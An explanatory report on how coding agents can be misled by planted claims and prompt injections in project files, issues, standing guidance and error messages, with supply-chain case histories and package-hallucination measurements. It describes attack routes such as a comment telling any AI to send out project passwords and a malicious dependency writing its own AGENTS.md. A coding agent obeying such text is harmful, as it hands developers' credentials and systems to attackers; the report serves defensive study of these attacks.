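# Social engineering of coding agents: planted claims about dependencies and security practice

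## How coding agents decide which libraries and security advice to trust

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project, edits its code and runs commands until it has completed a task. Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. Nearly every modern program relies on dependencies, outside code that programmers usually install as named packages. The packages come from a registry, a server such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Programmers used to pick the packages themselves and type the install command. An agent now often does both, and it chooses packages partly based on text that other people wrote.

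Social engineering means deceiving someone into acting against their own interests, rather than breaking through a technical safeguard. For example, a caller might pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password. An attacker may be able to steer a coding agent in a similar way with a planted claim, which is false or misleading text placed where the agent will read it and meant to change which library, version or security practice it chooses. How easily this works depends a good deal on what happens between reading a file and running a command.

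### From "set up this project" to running code

Suppose a developer copies a Python project from the code-sharing site GitHub and asks an agent to set it up. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents nearly the same request, asking them to read the project files, install all the dependencies, and check that the main module loads. The agent starts with the README, the project's introductory page, which usually includes brief installation instructions. It also opens the manifest, the file that lists the dependencies and which versions to install. This file is often `requirements.txt` in Python and `package.json` in JavaScript.

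The agent forms an install command from these files. It may copy the README's line word for word or build its own from the manifest, and it decides whatever the files leave open. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) separates several decisions: whether to use a library at all, which package, which version, whether something already in the project would do, and how to record the choice in the manifest. The project files determine most of these in a setup task, but the agent makes the decisions itself when the user asks for a new feature.

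Coding agents often choose dependency versions from memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, wrote 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency, and gave them to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among the runs that added the expected package, Opus declared an out-of-date version in 42 of 146 and DeepSeek in 54 of 139. Out-of-date versions were rare where the agents used a tool that looks up the latest release. No such tool exists for GitHub Actions, a system for automating builds and tests, so both agents wrote the version from memory, and it was out of date in all 30 runs of each. For Java projects built with Maven, Opus looked up release data on Maven Central, the registry that Maven uses, in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. In one run, DeepSeek saw the newest release of a database connector but chose an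 older one "for predictability". The tasks contained no planted material, and an out-of-date version isn't necessarily vulnerable, so the figures are best read as a measure of how often agents skip or override a lookup.

The package manager, usually pip for Python, then takes over. According to PyPA's official manual page, *pip install*, pip identifies what the user requested, resolves which packages and versions satisfy the request, builds those that need building, and installs them. It matches packages by name and takes the latest version that the constraints allow. By default it looks on PyPI, but a command-line option or a line in the requirements file can add other registries. Pip then searches all of them with no order of priority and takes the latest allowed version it finds, regardless of who runs the server. If two registries offer the same version, pip treats them as interchangeable.

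Each package can also bring its own dependencies. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2019 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

Installing a package can run its code before anyone uses it. If pip downloads a package in source form, the package has to be built, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that this runs the package's own code with the user's permissions. PyPA's *Secure installs* describes an option that avoids the build by refusing source packages. Code in a prebuilt package can still run on first import, and an agent that has to check its work will import the package almost immediately. The agent's process typically has the same access as the developer, including API keys and cloud credentials.

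npm used to run packages' install scripts automatically. That changed in July 2026 with version 12. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that this version runs install scripts only if the user allows it, and by default no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. Older accounts of npm therefore overstate what a default install now executes. npm stores the list of approved scripts in `package.json`, so reviewers have another entry to watch in that file.

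### The model and the harness

An agent has two parts, a language model and a harness. The model reads text and proposes the next action. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and standing instructions, and controls whether a proposed action goes ahead. Some harnesses also accept hooks, which are the user's own programs that run at fixed points in the loop. Sharma and colleagues point out that a hook can block a command regardless of how the model assesses it. Similarly, Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, says in its documentation that instructions in a prompt or a project's CLAUDE.md file affect what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces what it may do.

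A false sentence in a README first influences the model. The harness may then block the resulting action, but harnesses differ in what they block. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start by default in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. Its default rules block commands that download code and immediately run it, as well as pointing a registry mirror at an outside host that doesn't fit the task. They allow the agent to install dependencies that the manifest already declares. This is sensible because setup would stall otherwise, but the rules would also seem to allow a false entry that has already reached the manifest.

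In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the CLAUDE.md file, but not the other files or web pages the agent has read. Hostile text in a README therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier also has to evaluate an install command without the paragraph that prompted it.

Codex, OpenAI's agent, relies more on isolation. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. Network access is off by default on a developer's machine, so downloading a package normally requires approval. The cloud version installs the specified dependencies in a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline unless the user changes the setting. Isolation limits where a package's code can send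 data, but it doesn't establish that the package was the right one.

Asking the user for approval is also a weaker check than it sounds. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for its own replacement for the prompts, and it grants that most of them probably concerned safe, routine commands. Still, a developer who approves nearly everything is unlikely to notice a missing hyphen in a package name. Detection can also depend on the harness, as Bagmar and Saraf found when the same model caught an attack in one harness and missed it in another.

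### What agents read, and who can write it

The setup request involves only a few files, but an agent reads much more over a working day. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents states that the cloud agent can take a task from an issue (a bug report or request on the project's page), a comment on a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or a chat message, and combines it with other relevant context. Agents also load standing guidance, such as AGENTS.md, rules files and skills, which they treat as trusted instructions for many tasks.

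| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | What false text there can change |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The developer, who may paste in text from elsewhere | Any choice of package, source, version or security practice |
| README and other documentation | Maintainers; outsiders whose pull request a maintainer accepts; anyone, in a project of their own | The package, source or version in the install command; advice on secure settings |
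| Manifest and build configuration | The same people | The package, its version, and the registry that supplies it |
| Source code and comments | The same people, plus the authors of any dependency the agent inspects | Security practice, such as whether the agent adds a check; sometimes the package |
| Issues and pull requests | On many public projects, anyone with an account | The package or version in a proposed fix; whether a change looks safe |
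| Standing guidance | Maintainers and the developer; publishers of shared skills; programs that run inside the project | All four choices, repeated across many tasks |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | The recommended package, source or version; security advice |
| Program output, such as error messages | The authors of whatever program or package prints it | The package that seems to be missing; whether a warning seems to matter |

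People without write access to a project can still influence what a coding agent reads. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* states that the agent responds only to users with write access, and that GitHub filters out characters that don't show on the page. The write-access rule limits who can start the agent, but a maintainer can still give it an issue that a stranger wrote. Web search has a similar gap. By default, Codex reads from an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to hostile live pages, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

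Documentation may be the easiest part of a project to alter without much scrutiny. Bagmar and Saraf argue that maintainers often approve documentation-only pull requests with little review, and that reviewers regard an extra registry in an install line as standard practice. Their search of GitHub found the relevant pip option in more than 5,500 README files and 6,900 requirements files. Those counts are rough and include copies of projects. Most uses are presumably legitimate, which makes malicious ones harder to spot.

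An attack through one row of the table can also enable an attack through another. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious dependency wrote its own AGENTS.md file into a project, and Codex treated the file as trusted context. The attacker first needed a malicious package in place, but that package could then influence the agent's later work as well as run its own code.

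### Planted claims and prompt injections

A planted claim gives the agent false information, whereas an indirect prompt injection gives it instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A comment in source code could do either. If the comment falsely states that another part of the program has already checked the user's input, an agent that leaves out a check as a result is still doing its user's task, but with bad information. If the comment tells any AI system reading the file to copy the project's passwords to an outside address, an agent that complies is carrying out someone else's task.

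Defenders have reason to treat false claims separately from attempts to hijack a model's behavior. Anthropic describes a probe that scans files, web pages and tool output for hijacking attempts. A scanner of this type would probably miss a wrong version number in an otherwise ordinary list, because the list contains no such attempt. Catching the error requires checking the version number against a source such as a registry or vulnerability database.

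Setup instructions blur the distinction between planted claims and commands. An install line in a README is a legitimate command, because the developer asked the agent to follow the project's instructions. If an attacker changes a package name in that line, it falsely implies that the project needs that package, which makes it closer to a planted claim. Standing guidance is harder to classify because agents are supposed to obey it. A false house rule about which library to use is both a false claim and a command. Error messages that recommend installing something are also mixed, although every agent that Bagmar and Saraf tested declined to follow the one they planted. It helps to ask whether the agent would go wrong merely by believing the text, or only by obeying it.

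### Three properties of a sound install

Bagmar and Saraf propose that every installed package should be *authentic*, *intended*, and *safe*. An authentic package comes from a trusted registry, and an intended package has the name of the one the developer actually needs. They define a safe package as one with no known unpatched vulnerability in the requested version.

Authenticity can fail without causing harm. For example, a README may still point to a former maintainer's personal server, and the agent gets a good copy of the right package only because the server's owner is honest. In the hostile version, called dependency confusion, an attacker gets the package manager to install a public or attacker-run package instead of the intended one. Suppose a company keeps a private package at version 1.4 on its own registry, and developers add that registry alongside PyPI. If an outsider publishes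 a package with the same name and a higher version number on PyPI, pip picks the outsider's. NVD's *CVE-2018-20225*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this behavior and notes that the attack requires the name to be free on the public registry. An attacker who controls the added registry can also use it to offer a well-known public package under an inflated version number.

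The database marks that entry as disputed, and the disagreement is real. Python's *PEP 766*, a proposal about how installers should choose among registries, acknowledges that attackers have exploited the highest-version rule and mentions that uv, another Python installer, calls it "unsafe-best-match". The proposal still argues that pip's default isn't intrinsically unsafe, because the danger comes from adding a registry that may be malicious. That defense seems weak for a coding agent, since an attacker may control the text that adds the registry.

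The machine-learning library scikit-learn illustrates a failure of intention. Programmers import it in their code as `sklearn`, and many try to install it from PyPI under that name. They get a deprecated placeholder with a warning to install scikit-learn instead. Bagmar and Saraf counted about 1.77 million downloads of the placeholder in 30 days. Typosquatting exploits the same kind of slip. An attacker registers a name that differs from a real package's by perhaps one letter or a hyphen, then waits for someone to install it by mistake or plants the wrong name in a document.

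Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, an error known as package hallucination. Sharma and colleagues explain that an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it. The next agent that generates the name then finds a real package. This attack, called slopsquatting, doesn't require a person to make a mistake or the project to contain false text. Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until somebody registers it.

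A package can be authentic and the one the developer intended, and still be unsafe. If a requirements file specifies version 2.30.0 of `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, the installer downloads the real library from PyPI, but that version has a published vulnerability. A program that never runs the faulty code is unaffected, and the developer has time to upgrade, whereas malicious code that runs during installation leaves no time to do so.

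The third property depends on what is already known. If an attacker takes over a real maintainer's account and publishes a malicious release under the right name on PyPI, the release has all three properties until somebody reports it. The properties also apply only to packages. An agent that skips a security check because it accepted a false assurance about the project's own code may not install anything.

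## Case reports of supply-chain attacks that deceived people

Attackers deceived programmers about packages for years before coding agents existed. Maintainers, registries and security researchers have written up several of these supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already rely on. Some victims trusted a package's name or an ordinary-looking request, while others trusted a person who had spent weeks or years seeming helpful.

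The write-ups show that a deception worked at least once, but not how often it fails. Nobody counts the maintainers who ignored a stranger's offer of help or closed a fake login page. The sample is also skewed because someone had to notice each attack before anyone could describe it, so attacks with no visible symptom may well be missing. Programmers found two of the most serious attacks only by looking into minor oddities, a warning message in one case and a slow login in the other.

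### Plausible names

The closest thing to a measurement of how people handle wrong package names comes from Nikolai Tschacher's bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg. He uploaded packages under 214 misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports that the experiment ran from November 2015 to January 2016. An algorithm generated 166 of the names as typos of two chosen package names, and Tschacher picked the others by guessing how people misspell. The packages did no damage, but each sent some information about the machine to a university server and warned users that they had probably installed the wrong package.

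*Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016) reproduces Tschacher's summary, which gives 45,334 requests from 17,289 distinct internet addresses. Bagmar and Saraf cite the 45,334 requests as installations over two weeks. Tschacher explains that there were more requests than addresses mainly because pip ran each package's setup file twice, so around 17,000 machines is the better figure. Most of them, 15,221, installed from PyPI. Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016) also gives a longer collection period, about two months in two phases. Edge reports that 43% of the installers had administrator rights, while Help Net Security puts the share at about half.

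This count can't give a human error rate, because nobody knows how many people typed the right names during the same weeks. It also counts addresses rather than people. Roughly a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace belonged to Amazon's cloud service, so some were probably used by automated builds repeating a mistake in a file.

Some of the names weren't typos. Tschacher's program also searched users' command histories for other names they had wrongly tried to install, such as modules that already come with Python. He registered some of these for the second phase, and Edge reports that this worked well. Such names are sensible guesses at what ought to exist, much like the names that language models invent.

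The on-screen warning seems to have had little effect. Very few people visited the page it linked to, and Help Net Security infers that most users never noticed anything wrong. Some may have read the warning without clicking the link. Either way, the package's code was already running when the warning appeared.

Security researcher Alex Birsan showed that a supply-chain attack can work even when the package name is correct, unlike typosquatting, which relies on someone getting the name wrong. In the second half of 2020, SecurityWeek reported, Birsan found hundreds of JavaScript package names that companies used internally but nobody had claimed on npm, then published code under those names. More than 35 organizations were vulnerable, including Apple and Microsoft, and most had over 1,000 employees. When the research came out in February 2021, Willison (2021) noted that it had earned more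 than $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws.

Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* identifies the attack's biggest advantage as needing no human error at the moment of installation. Developers had already built a mistaken belief into their configuration, that a private name would always fetch the private package. Over 75% of the installations that reported back to Birsan came from companies using npm packages, but JavaScript names were also the easiest to find. Birsan identified internal Ruby names at only eight organizations, four of which were vulnerable. This is one of the few success rates in these cases, though the sample is tiny.

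In December 2022 an attack of the same type took data from users of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. PyTorch kept a dependency called torchtriton on its own registry, and somebody registered the same name on PyPI. According to PyTorch (2022), people who installed the nightly version (a daily test build) on Linux with pip between December 25 and 30 received the stranger's package. The stable releases weren't affected. PyTorch said pip installed the stranger's package because PyPI "takes precedence" over other registries. Pip's manual describes no such priority, so pip more likely chose the package because it had a higher version number.

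The fake package contained a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them to an outside server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reported more than 2,300 downloads in a week. Fewer people probably lost data, because PyTorch found that the program ran only when a user's code imported the package, which PyTorch itself doesn't do by default. Bagmar and Saraf, however, write that the theft affected anyone who ran the standard install.

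The person who registered the name apologized and described the episode as security research. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise*, this person said they had reported the flaw to Facebook on December 29, the day before PyTorch learned of the package, and had deleted all the data. Some experts doubted the story because an ethical researcher would not have needed SSH keys. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under its name on PyPI.

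### Routine-looking requests

Attackers can imitate the administrative messages that package maintainers routinely receive. On September 8, 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained the widely used JavaScript packages chalk and debug, received an email that appeared to come from npm. It asked Junon to update the account's two-factor authentication and threatened to lock the account two days later. Junon followed the link and logged in to a fake site, and the attacker then published malicious versions of at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week.

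Security researchers noticed the releases and alerted Junon the same day, and npm removed them within hours. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments that people made in their browsers. Early estimates put the theft at about a thousand dollars or less, so download counts are a poor measure of the damage.

A worm called Shai-Hulud followed later that month. VentureBeat traces it to a single phished maintainer account, from which it copied itself into more than 500 packages and collected npm tokens, cloud credentials and GitHub secrets. The attacker had to deceive only one person, because the worm then spread using stolen credentials.

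The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, is a less clear case of deception. The attacker opened a pull request with harmful text in the name of its branch, the separate line of work that holds a proposed change. An automated GitHub workflow executed that text without waiting for a reviewer, and the attacker could then add a cryptocurrency miner to official releases. Bagmar and Saraf present the attack as the abuse of a documentation change, in a project with 8.9 million monthly downloads from PyPI. The pull request's title did describe it as a README edit, but the title probably mattered little because the workflow ran without review.

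After a user pointed out that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, the maintainers published a replacement that they mistakenly believed was clean. It contained the same miner. Two more malicious releases appeared a few days later. The harm was mostly stolen computing time.

### Trusted identities

In 2018, event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data, had between 1.5 and 2 million downloads a week and a maintainer who had lost interest in it. A GitHub user called right9ctrl offered to help, sometime between August 5 and September 4 according to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022) in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. The user proposed a feature that somebody had requested in 2015 and the maintainer had welcomed. The maintainer gave right9ctrl full publishing rights.

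The newcomer first made a series of harmless changes, including new examples and an updated README. On September 9 they added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which was also harmless at the time. The malicious version appeared on October 5, and new installs picked it up automatically because event-stream's manifest accepted a range of versions. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* dates the malicious version's arrival to September 9 and so omits this delay. The delay matters for defenders because even a careful review of the September change and the code it brought in would have found nothing wrong.

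In the *statement on event-stream compromise*, the maintainer, dominictarr (2018), recalled that the newcomer "looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". Sharing publishing rights with contributors had been common practice since the early days of npm, and maintaining an unwanted package brought no reward. The statement is a defense written under heavy criticism, but it believably explains why the handover didn't feel risky.

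On October 29 a developer reported an unexpected warning about an outdated function in another tool, nodemon. Nobody recognized the attack behind it until November 20, and npm removed the malicious code on November 26. Red Hat's *Malicious dependencies in the nodejs ecosystem (event-stream)* reports that users had downloaded the affected version several million times by then.

The code had no effect in nearly all of those downloads because it worked only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. Copay's developers first said that no affected build had reached the public, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 had. The code targeted the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Arvanitis and colleagues write that it directly affected several users.

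The attackers who compromised axios, the most popular JavaScript library for making web requests, in 2026 put far more work into a false identity. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of the post-mortem by the library's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. The workspace had channels full of LinkedIn posts, along with profiles of supposed staff and of other open-source maintainers. A video meeting on Microsoft Teams followed, apparently with several people present.

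During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. Saayman assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was malware that gave the attackers remote access. The attackers' preparation made this one small installation seem normal. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, finds this understandable because people who are about to be late for a meeting click "yes" to whatever the software requires.

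The attackers used Saayman's npm credentials to publish a malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on March 31 and another for an older release line about 40 minutes later. Both added a new dependency whose install script downloaded malware for the machine's operating system. Users began reporting the problem around 01:00, and the attackers used the stolen account to delete the reports. Another axios collaborator alerted the community to the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the two versions at 03:15.

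Google's security team has linked the attack to a North Korean group that it calls UNC1069. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, base this on the malware and on servers the group had used before. They report that the two affected packages typically have more than 100 million and 83 million weekly downloads. The actual harm is much less certain. They warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating, but that estimate covers several attacks from the same weeks. One confirmed victim, the monitoring company Datadog, disclosed in Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* that the attack had affected several components it maintains.

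The axios project had adopted newer safeguards for publishing, but VentureBeat reported that the attacker got around them with a stolen long-lived access token. The default settings npm introduced in July 2026 would have stopped this install script unless the user had allowed it, but they wouldn't have stopped malicious code in the library itself.

### Social pressure

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and without pay. In October 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following spring, other accounts with little history complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and that XZ needed a new maintainer. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take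 on a larger role.

By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. Version 5.6.0, from February 2024, contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux machines through their remote login service. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public source repository, where reviewers were more likely to look. Jia Tan also urged Linux distributions to adopt the new version.

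Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed in March 2024 that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ and published the finding on March 29. The backdoor had reached test and development versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but hardly any stable ones, and there are no known victims.

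Two and a half years of preparation therefore produced no measured harm, mostly because one person looked into a short delay. It is unclear how much the complaints influenced Collin's decision to promote Jia Tan, since he might have promoted a productive volunteer without any pressure, as event-stream's maintainer did. Most observers think the same people controlled Jia Tan and the complaining accounts, but nobody has publicly proved it.

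State-backed groups seem willing to keep funding supply-chain attacks. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that Amazon had linked a surge in open-source supply-chain attacks to a North Korean group.

### How the cases carry over to coding agents

These cases apply to coding agents mostly by analogy. The analogy assumes that an agent reading a false claim is in roughly the same position as a person reading it, and only experiments can test that assumption. Attackers have also begun to target agents directly. The table lists the text in which an agent could encounter each kind of deception.

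| What the deception relied on | Cases involving people | Where an agent could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible name | Tschacher's experiment, Birsan's research, torchtriton | Install lines, manifests, web pages, and names the model produces itself |
| A routine-looking request | September 2025 phishing, partly Ultralytics | Setup steps, error messages, issues and pull requests |
| A trusted identity | event-stream, axios | Standing guidance, comments that appear to come from a maintainer, new releases of a trusted package |
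| Social pressure | XZ Utils | Discussion threads on issues and pull requests |

Attacks that exploit package names carry over best from people to coding agents. According to *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025), a wrong name can come from a typing error, a copied tutorial or a language model's invention. The last two apply directly to agents, though agents correct many obvious misspellings. Birsan's research and the torchtriton attack barely depend on a comparison between people and agents, because a package manager resolves a name the same way whoever runs the command.

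Bagmar and Saraf argue that agents make matters worse by removing the glance a person gives a command before pressing Enter. Tschacher's results are a reason not to overrate that glance, since it failed on thousands of machines. But the results don't include the total number of mistakes, so they can't show how many the glance caught.

Most requests an agent handles during setup are routine, and it can't refuse them all and still be useful. An agent isn't hurrying to join a meeting, but a missing component may keep it from finishing a task. It is an open question whether this sways a model as time pressure sways people, although the planted error message in Bagmar and Saraf's tests failed.

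When an attack comes through a trusted identity, the deception may be over before a coding agent is involved. Anyone who installed the newest axios release on the morning of March 31 got malware from the right registry under the right name, even if everything written in their own project was true. Looking up the latest release, usually a good habit, would have led an agent to the malicious one. An older version chosen from memory would have been safe only if the agent had pinned that exact version, because the range notation common in `package.json` accepts newer compatible releases and could have fetched the malware. Larsen and colleagues advise developers to pin axios to a version known to be safe.

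The comparison is weakest for social pressure. An agent doesn't wear down over months of complaints, and many sessions start without any memory of earlier ones. That lack of memory could also make it harder for the agent to notice that an account is new, or that several accounts always turn up together. Fatigue may matter more for the people who supervise agents. A developer who approves dozens of harmless commands a day may tire of checking them, much as a maintainer tires of reviewing patches.

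Coding agents could also make such attacks harder to discover. A warning exposed the event-stream attack, and a delay exposed the XZ Utils attack. Neither stopped anyone from finishing their work, but someone found each one strange and spent hours investigating it. An agent that installs packages and then reports success may never mention such details.

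## Measurements of package names that models invent

Tschacher took some of his package names from people's failed installs. Researchers can collect made-up names from a language model much faster by giving it thousands of programming questions and checking whether each package in its answers exists. They usually report the share of named packages that don't exist as a hallucination rate.

The rate at which models invent package names covers only the first step of slopsquatting. Researchers have studied this step much more thoroughly than how often anyone registers or installs the invented names.

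### From an answer to a percentage

The standard method comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025). About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. The rest were coding requests that a language model wrote, each based on the description of a heavily downloaded package.

Spracklen and colleagues collected package names from install commands rather than import lines, because import lines name modules, which can differ from the packages that contain them. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so they also asked each model which packages its code required and, in a separate query, which packages the original task required. This imitates a developer who gets an error about a missing package and asks the same model what to install.

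They then looked up every name in lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024, and counted a missing name as invented. This method misses the invented names that were already dangerous, because any name an attacker had registered by then would have been on the lists and counted as real.

Researchers also have to choose a denominator. The share of mentions is the number of invented names divided by the number of package names in all the answers, counting repeats. The share of answers is the number of answers with at least one invented name divided by the number of answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions and names 40 packages, and the two that don't exist are in the same answer. The share of mentions is 5%, and the share of answers is 10%. If the model refuses ten more questions and the refusals count as answers, the share of mentions stays at 5%, but the share of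 answers falls to 5%. The share of answers is closer to the risk a developer takes with each request, although it makes a model that often refuses look safer.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist. They invented 205,474 distinct names. The average share of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download.

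The commercial group consisted of three OpenAI models, and most of the open models were small, so the gap reflects size as well as openness. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while the best open model had 13.63%. Spracklen and colleagues found a rate of 4.05% for GPT-4, but an earlier blog post by the researcher Lanyado had reported 22.2%. Such a large difference for the same model is a reason to distrust comparisons across studies with different methods.

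An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model keeps producing it. The researchers sampled 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Because every prompt had already produced an invented name, these figures don't measure how likely an ordinary question is to produce one.

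Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Models invented package names much more often at very high temperatures, but they still did so at the lowest ones, presumably because an invented name was sometimes the most probable answer. Of the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the models compared.

### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models between April 22 and 28, 2026, and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in the earlier versions.

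| Model | Share of mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Share of answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

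GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate of invented package names when measured by mentions, but the best when measured by answers. Nearly a third of its responses were refusals, a category in which Churilov includes responses without usable code. The model ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the result may not represent how people normally use it.

The best of the five performs about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did two years earlier, which suggests that progress on this problem has been slow. However, Churilov extracted names from import lines as well as install commands, whereas Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates misleadingly low. These differences could easily hide a small rise or fall between 2024 and 2026.

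Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. This finding rests on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, and the version tested is somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek's service returned a different version's identifier during the same period. Churilov limits the finding to leading models and expects that smaller models may still have rates like those of 2024.

Every model invented package names at a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's more varied naming habits give models more ways to build a plausible wrong name, but didn't test this. Models also invented names more often when answering prompts written by a language model (roughly 5% of mentions) than when answering real questions from Stack Overflow (2% to 3%). The headline rates therefore depend on the mix of prompts, half of which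 are artificial.

### How researchers came to count correct code as invented

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Much of the later drop came from recognizing that some of the "invented" names were in correct code. Many Python libraries, like scikit-learn, have an import name that differs from the package name. If a researcher looks up the import name on PyPI as though it were a package name and finds nothing, a correct import line is counted as a hallucination.

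Version 4 removes these cases with an existing table that matches about 1,157 import names to their packages. It also checks names against the live registries, in two rounds a day apart, and determines whether each package existed when the model named it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed but were missing from the old lists, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Rarer import names aren't in the table, so some correct imports probably still count as invented.

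Churilov didn't excuse a name if it also appeared in an install command, because pip fetches whatever has been published under that exact name. A name that is correct in an import line can therefore be dangerous after `pip install`. This matters for coding agents, which often have to work out what to install from a program's imports.

Another dispute concerns standard-library modules. Python's `os` and `math` need no installation and aren't on PyPI, so a simple lookup counts them as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that this mistake added 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points to its measured rates of invented Python packages, depending on how the answers were generated. It concludes that earlier studies overstated Python's rate by up to 9.4 points.

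That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They measured the error in their own small models, which they had asked for a bare list of packages. When Churilov applied the same correction, it removed nothing. The 2024 baseline may still be affected, since Spracklen and colleagues also asked models to list packages. Only a recount of their data would show by how much.

### Names that several models share

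All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. The count was 127 in an earlier version, partly because it included 26 names that came only from correct import lines. The 104 names are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the data, but by Churilov's counts they account for about 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package.

This concentration could help an attacker, who could reach users of several companies' models by registering a single name. It also helps registries, since reserving a short list of names would address much of the problem. PyPI already blocks some names, but its security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the PyPI names on the earlier list open to registration. Socket, a software security company, judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Churilov hasn't repeated the assessment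 for the corrected list.

A little over half of the shared names are one character away from a real package, so they resemble ordinary typos. Of the other 50, four are in npm namespaces that belong to an organization, where outsiders cannot publish, and a simple spelling comparison would probably miss the remaining 46.

### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov sent the list of shared names to PyPI and Socket on April 29, 2026, and accidentally published it the next day in a public code repository. It stayed there until November 7. Churilov then used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

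By November 7, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1.1%), including one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others. Names that all five models invent might attract more interest even without publication, so the main test compared them with names that exactly four models invent, matched for length and how often they came up. In this comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5.

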